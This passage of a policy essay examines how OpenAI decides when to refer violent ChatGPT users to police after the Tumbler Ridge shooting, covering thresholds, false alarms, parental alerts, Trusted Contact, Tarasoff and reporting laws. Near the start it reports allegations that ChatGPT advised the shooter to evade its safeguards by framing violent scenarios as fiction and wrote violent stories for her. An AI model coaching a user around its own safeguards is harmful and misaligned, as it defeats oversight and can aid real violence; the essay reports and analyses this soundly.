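For months the public knew little about the conversations themselves. OpenAI refused to share them with the provincial government, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that in October the company challenged the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents.

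In September, Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine's article doesn't describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). OpenAI has since lost an attempt to keep her ChatGPT logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. A 90-page lawsuit describes the conversations in detail and alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

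These allegations make it harder to decide how reviewers should treat fiction. Realistic stories can cause a large share of a violence detector's false alarms, so a company might want its reviewers to dismiss flags on anything that reads like a story. If the allegations are accurate, that policy would also clear a user who hid real intentions in a story.

### The similar accounts that led to nothing

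Whether OpenAI's threshold was too high depends on how many other accounts looked like this one but belonged to people who never attacked anyone. OpenAI hasn't published that number. Its June 2025 decision looks plainly wrong now that we know about the attack, but we can't judge the threshold from this case alone.

The table shows how much it matters, assuming that OpenAI refers every similar account and that the police prevent one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise follow.

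| Similar accounts for each future attacker | Share of referrals that concern a future attacker | Referrals for each attack prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |

Most people would probably accept 100 unnecessary police visits, or even 1,000, to prevent an attack that would kill eight people. But suppose one visit in 5,000 causes a death, the invented figure used earlier for suicide. In the last row, the visits would then cause 20 deaths for each attack they prevented. They would cause as many deaths as they prevented at 40,000 referrals per prevented attack, or 4,000 similar accounts for each attacker.

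We know about Van Rootselaar's account because she carried out an attack. If another user wrote the same things that month and then lost interest, newspapers would have had no reason to report it. Her case therefore shows that OpenAI's process can miss an attacker, but not how many more harmless people a looser rule would refer to the police. O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account doesn't show this either, because a rule of referring every banned user would also have caught her.

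OpenAI could answer part of the question from its own records. It could collect the accounts it banned for violence in mid-2025, remove identifying details, and have reviewers rate them without knowing what happened later. If her account ranked third out of 500, a slightly lower threshold would have caught her while referring few others, but if it ranked 300th, catching her would have meant referring hundreds. Reviewers who don't recognize the case would now be hard to find, and the company would still need police records to learn what the other users did.

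#### Whether the attack was imminent

An attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man with conspiring in the shooting, and their complaint describes messages about preparing for it from November 2025 onward. If the plan took shape only in November, the reviewers in June may have correctly applied a faulty rule.

It may also be a mistake to expect one decision to last eight months. The June chats may have shown that she was more dangerous than most users without showing when she would act. A change in her messages might have helped indicate when, but after OpenAI banned her account, it could see new messages only on a second account that it hadn't connected to her. Even without knowing how many similar accounts there are, it is clear that a company should notice when someone it has banned for violence comes back, and reassess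 them.

It is also unclear what the police would have done with a referral. TechCrunch notes that they already knew Van Rootselaar because they had gone to her family's home after she started a fire there. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. The chats might have given officers a reason to keep the guns or watch her more closely, or they might have become one more report about someone the police had visited several times without preventing the attack.

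### Ending chats and alerting parents

A company has options between showing a banner and calling the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

Ending a chat by mistake does little harm to most users, so by the threshold rule ChatGPT can do it at a fairly low level of risk. A novelist who loses a scene will be annoyed. It does more harm to a user who was angry and starting to calm down, and it doesn't put that user in touch with anyone who could help.

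Parental alerts do bring in another person. Since autumn 2025, parents and teenagers have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts. When software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversations, and the alert gives them only the information they need to keep their child safe.

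OpenAI has since widened the alerts. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on an alert for paused accounts. In August it said it would add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI automatically places users it believes are under 18 in the teen version, as its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains, but parents receive alerts only if the accounts are linked. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, even explicit messages about suicide on newly linked accounts produced no alert.

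Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her account. If the July 2026 rule had existed then and her mother had linked their accounts, her mother would have learned of the ban and might have locked up the guns or asked a doctor for help. But her mother was also one of the two people Van Rootselaar killed at home, so telling a parent can be risky.

Alerting a parent can make things worse for a suicidal teenager who is afraid of that parent, or if the alert reveals a secret that caused the distress. A reviewer who sees this in the conversation has a good reason to depart from a rule to alert parents, much as Meehl thought a broken leg was a good reason to depart from a formula. OpenAI doesn't say whether its reviewers may make such exceptions.

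#### Trusted Contact

Adults got a similar option in May 2026, when OpenAI launched Trusted Contact. A user chooses someone, such as a friend, to be notified if the user may need support. The user agrees to this in advance, presumably at a calmer time, which avoids many of the problems of an unannounced police visit. Consent also makes a false alarm less harmful, since a friend who phones unnecessarily has probably done no harm, so the company can send the notification at a lower level of risk.

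The friend can find out things the company can't, such as whether the user has just lost a job or is writing a novel, because they know the user and can ask. But they aren't a clinician, and they may not see the message until morning.

The main weakness of the trusted-contact setting is that users have to turn it on, and NPR found that it was hard to locate. Suppose that one in 20 users at risk has chosen a contact, and that the software and reviewers recognize 80% of those who have. Contacts would then receive notifications about only 4% of all users at risk. Even perfect detection would raise that figure only to 5%, so making the setting easy to find could help more people than improving detection. The people in most danger may still not use it, because some have nobody to name and others don't want anyone to know.

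### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

People who think chatbot companies should have to warn others often cite the duties of therapists. The best-known source of those duties is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In that case, a patient told his therapist that he would kill a woman, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that when therapists know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

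The judges knew that predictions of violence were unreliable. The majority held that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and accepted some unnecessary warnings in order to save lives. A dissenting judge argued that the duty would make patients less willing to confide in therapists and lead to needless confinement. The judges weighed missed cases against false alarms without figures for either.

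The therapist in the case had told the campus police, who questioned the patient, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman. Her death is a reason to warn potential victims, but it is weak support for a duty to call the police, because the therapist had already done that and it hadn't worked.

A therapist knows the patient's name, has usually talked to them over several sessions, and can offer another appointment, change the treatment or arrange a hospital admission. A company that flags a user may have only text from an account under a false name, and if it bans the user, it loses the chance to ask another question. There is also no established standard for what a competent reviewer of chatbot conversations would notice, as there is for therapists.

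The base rates differ too. A threat to kill a particular woman is stronger evidence of intent when a patient tells a therapist than when a user types it to a chatbot. Many chatbot users who type such a threat are writing fiction or testing the system's limits, which patients rarely do in therapy.

California later passed a statute narrowing the therapist's liability, which now applies when a patient has told the therapist about a serious threat of physical violence against a victim whom the therapist could reasonably identify. OpenAI's revised criteria are broader, since a user doesn't have to mention a target. A company that followed the therapist's rule exactly might not have referred the Tumbler Ridge account, unless the chats named someone or identified the school.

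The idea of reasonable care carries over best. It would apply to how a company handles a case, including whether trained people read it and whether anyone follows up. A court could find a company careless on those points without deciding that it should have foreseen an attack.

### Crisis-protocol laws and mandatory reporting

Existing chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide, and they require much less than a police referral. California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to provide referrals to crisis services and to publish their protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025. Both laws set a low threshold for a mild response, which is consistent with the threshold rule.

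From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The public will then know how many referrals operators made, but not how many users were really suicidal or what happened to them.

Some laws require companies to report users to the authorities for other kinds of content. In the United States, online companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Possessing this material is itself a crime, so a reviewer can establish most of what matters by looking at the file, whereas reading a conversation can't confirm a prediction of future violence.

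The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to report danger. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. It is less clear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot. In its lawsuit, British Columbia is seeking a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

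#### For and against a duty to report

Supporters of mandatory reporting can argue that companies shouldn't set this threshold alone. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI stayed silent to protect its reputation and a planned stock market listing. Whether or not that is true, a company has a commercial interest in the decision. At present, whether a user is reported may also depend on which chatbot they use. A law would apply the same rule to every company, and voters could debate it.

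The best argument against it is that a company that fails to report an attacker may face lawsuits and terrible publicity, while the harm of a mistaken report falls on the user. Suppose a missed attacker costs a company $100 million and a mistaken report costs it $500 in staff time. If reporting an attacker would avoid the whole loss, the company saves money by reporting anyone whose risk is above about one in 200,000. A law that punishes only missed cases would push companies toward that threshold, as lawsuits already do. Victims' families and British Columbia have filed more than 30 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge.

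Police arrested a 13-year-old over a joke under Tennessee's reporting rule for schools, and reports about chatbot users could lead to similar arrests. Police who receive thousands of weak reports will also find it harder to spot the serious ones. Some users would stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, or would switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they write.

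These objections are weaker against a narrow duty. A law could require a report only when a user states a serious plan against a person or place that the company can identify, and could protect companies that reasonably decide not to report in other cases. This would produce fewer false alarms than a duty to report every threat, but it might not have required a report about Van Rootselaar, based on OpenAI's account of the June 2025 chats.

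### What companies publish about referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many involved a threat to a particular person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also didn't say how many chats it ended or how many accounts it banned or paused (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

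Two hundred police referrals a quarter is about 15 a week, from a service with more than a billion weekly users. In the earlier example, where ten in every million users were preparing serious violence, a second review left 57 flags per million users each week, which would be 57,000 for a billion users. Either dangerous users are much rarer than the example assumed, or OpenAI finds few of them, or it calls the police in only a very small share of the cases its reviewers take seriously, but we can't tell which from the number of referrals.

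OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it linked to two news reports in support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun in June, so this referral wasn't one of the 200 from the third quarter.

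The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have put a man in jail for almost two months over something he would never have done. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators couldn't tell whether he had raised the subject or was answering a question, or whether the conversation was fiction. A company that reports a user should at least send the whole conversation.

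The other figures OpenAI publishes cover government requests for user data. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the second half of 2025. It disclosed data in response to one of those ten, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. These figures don't show how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative, or whether it was right to. Facebook published how often it contacted emergency responders, but not how often it was right to.

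OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will cover how well its safeguards work, but it hasn't committed to publishing any specific figures, such as referrals by country. To estimate a PPV, readers would need the number of referrals of each kind and what the police found. To estimate how many dangerous users the company misses, they would also need follow-up on a sample of people whom reviewers cleared.

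Even these figures would need careful interpretation. An arrest doesn't prove that the person would have attacked, and if officers talk someone out of an attack, the referral may be recorded as a false alarm.
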